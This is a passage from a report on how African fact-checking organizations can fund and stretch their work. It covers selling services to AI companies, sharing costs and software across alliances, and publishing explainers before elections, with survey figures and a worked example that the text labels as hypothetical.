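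Fact-checkers may also have to check claims made by their research customers. A bank that commissions a study of financial scams may later make a misleading claim about its own fees. Fact-checkers can reduce this conflict of interest by publishing the names of their clients, as the IFCN code already requires them to do for large funders.

AI companies have bought very little from fact-checkers so far, although they look like natural customers because their chatbots answer new claims best when somebody has already published the facts. Only 2.9% of organizations, about four of the 137, had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, down from 5% in 2024.

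Fact-checkers have little to bargain with when dealing with AI companies, since most give their work away. In the survey, 62.8% let AI companies' software copy their websites, 22.6% didn't know whether they did, and only 24.8% required permission or payment for reuse. If they blocked the software, they could try to sell access, but a chatbot might then repeat a rumour about Ebola that PesaCheck had already disproved. Many fact-checkers would find that hard to justify, even if they badly needed the money.

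Selling new work avoids this dilemma. A company might pay for fast checks in Hausa or Amharic, or for tests of its model on local claims, because neither exists yet. South Africa's inquiry secured publishers the right to opt out of AI training but not a system for licensing their work, though it recommended letting them bargain as a group. A joint archive of ten years of African fact-checks would be worth more to a buyer than 59 separate archives.

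Peter Cunliffe-Jones told Nyariki in October 2025 that he was researching new revenue models for fact-checkers. He doesn't seem to have published the results.

### Sharing costs

An organization that can't raise more money can try to spend less per fact-check. PesaCheck's African Fact-Checking Alliance shifts part of the cost to partner newsrooms, which pay their own reporters and already have an audience. The Daily Maverick runs a similar fact-checking hub with Africa Check. But partners have money troubles too. The Daily Maverick cut about 15% of its operating costs in December 2024, according to the Reuters Institute.

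Fact-checkers are already cooperating more. In the IFCN survey, 58.4% of respondents worked with partners at least monthly in 2025, up from 35.3% a year earlier, and 77.4% belonged to a regional network. Some of this cooperation is probably a response to cuts.

Software may be the best thing to share, because it costs little to extend to another user. Full Fact's AI team has eight people, more than the entire full-time staff of many accredited organizations. The International Fact-Checking Network reports that Full Fact's system spots repeated claims and can rank new ones by likely harm, using Cunliffe-Jones's research. A five-person team could not build that alone. But the system's users depend on a British charity that has itself lost income, and fact-checkers have already lost CrowdTangle, which Meta closed.

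Sharing services can save only a limited amount. The hypothetical team's fixed costs are $72,000 a year. If it shared lawyers, accountants and software with two other teams and saved a third of that, it would free $24,000, enough to pay one and a half more checkers. The team lost four checkers when Meta halved its payment, so sharing could make up for more than a third of that loss.

The work that makes a fact-check trustworthy is harder to share. Doreen Wainainah of PesaCheck told Nyariki that the organization tries to have local experts who understand "the nuances within their countries". A regional hub can't replace these experts, and if it publishes a wrong verdict, all its partners may repeat the error.

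### Doing a different job

Fact-checkers could also get more out of their staff by preparing before false claims arrive. One way is to publish explainers, as Asiedu recommends. Kenyan organizations published them before the 2022 vote, on subjects including how people forge documents, according to The Conversation. Editors in Central and Eastern Europe also recommend detailed guides to complicated subjects such as postal voting, and partnerships with social workers and others whom rural communities trust, according to the Reuters Institute's *What fact-checkers in Central and Eastern Europe learnt* (2026).

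An explainer saves time when many claims rest on the same misunderstanding. Suppose 30 of the 120 claims that reach the hypothetical team each week of a campaign are about voting procedures. If staff can answer each in two hours using existing explainers, those claims take 60 of the team's 320 weekly hours. The other 260 hours are enough for 19 ordinary checks, so the team answers 49 claims a week instead of 24, and its coverage rises from 20% to 41%.

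These figures are invented, and they make the method look better than it is because they assume that the team guesses correctly what people will lie about. False claims about procedures and rumours about Ebola are fairly predictable, but a recording of a candidate's cloned voice is not. The team can still use an explainer to tell people in advance where to send such a recording.

Asiedu thinks electoral commissions and public broadcasters should also produce explainers, since they know the procedures and have national reach. This would reduce fact-checkers' costs. The approach works less well where people distrust the commission, as many did in Kenya in 2022.

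Asiedu also proposes keeping coalitions together between elections, which would be fairly cheap. A coordinator and an editor would cost about $32,000 a year at PesaCheck's old rate, roughly the size of one SUSTAIN grant. But donors would have to pay in years when little seems to be happening, which they have seldom done.

Other teams work offline. Catherine Adiniyi in Nigeria puts fact-checking into radio dramas in Pidgin, and Chris Chinaka supports clubs in Zimbabwean schools, allAfrica reports. Ebunoluwa Olafusi, who leads a fact-checking desk in a Nigerian newsroom, says that politicians now begin their statements by acknowledging that someone will check them. If that is common, checking a few prominent speakers could also make unchecked claims more accurate. But she is judging her own desk's influence, and politicians may expect to be checked without becoming more honest.

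Checking fewer, more harmful claims costs nothing extra in principle, but it can reduce income. A Malian freelancer paid per check loses money by spending three days on a dangerous vaccine rumour instead of debunking ten recycled photos, as does an organization whose platform contract pays by volume. Funders who want fact-checkers to concentrate on harmful claims would have to pay for staff time, as the SUSTAIN grants do, instead of paying per check.
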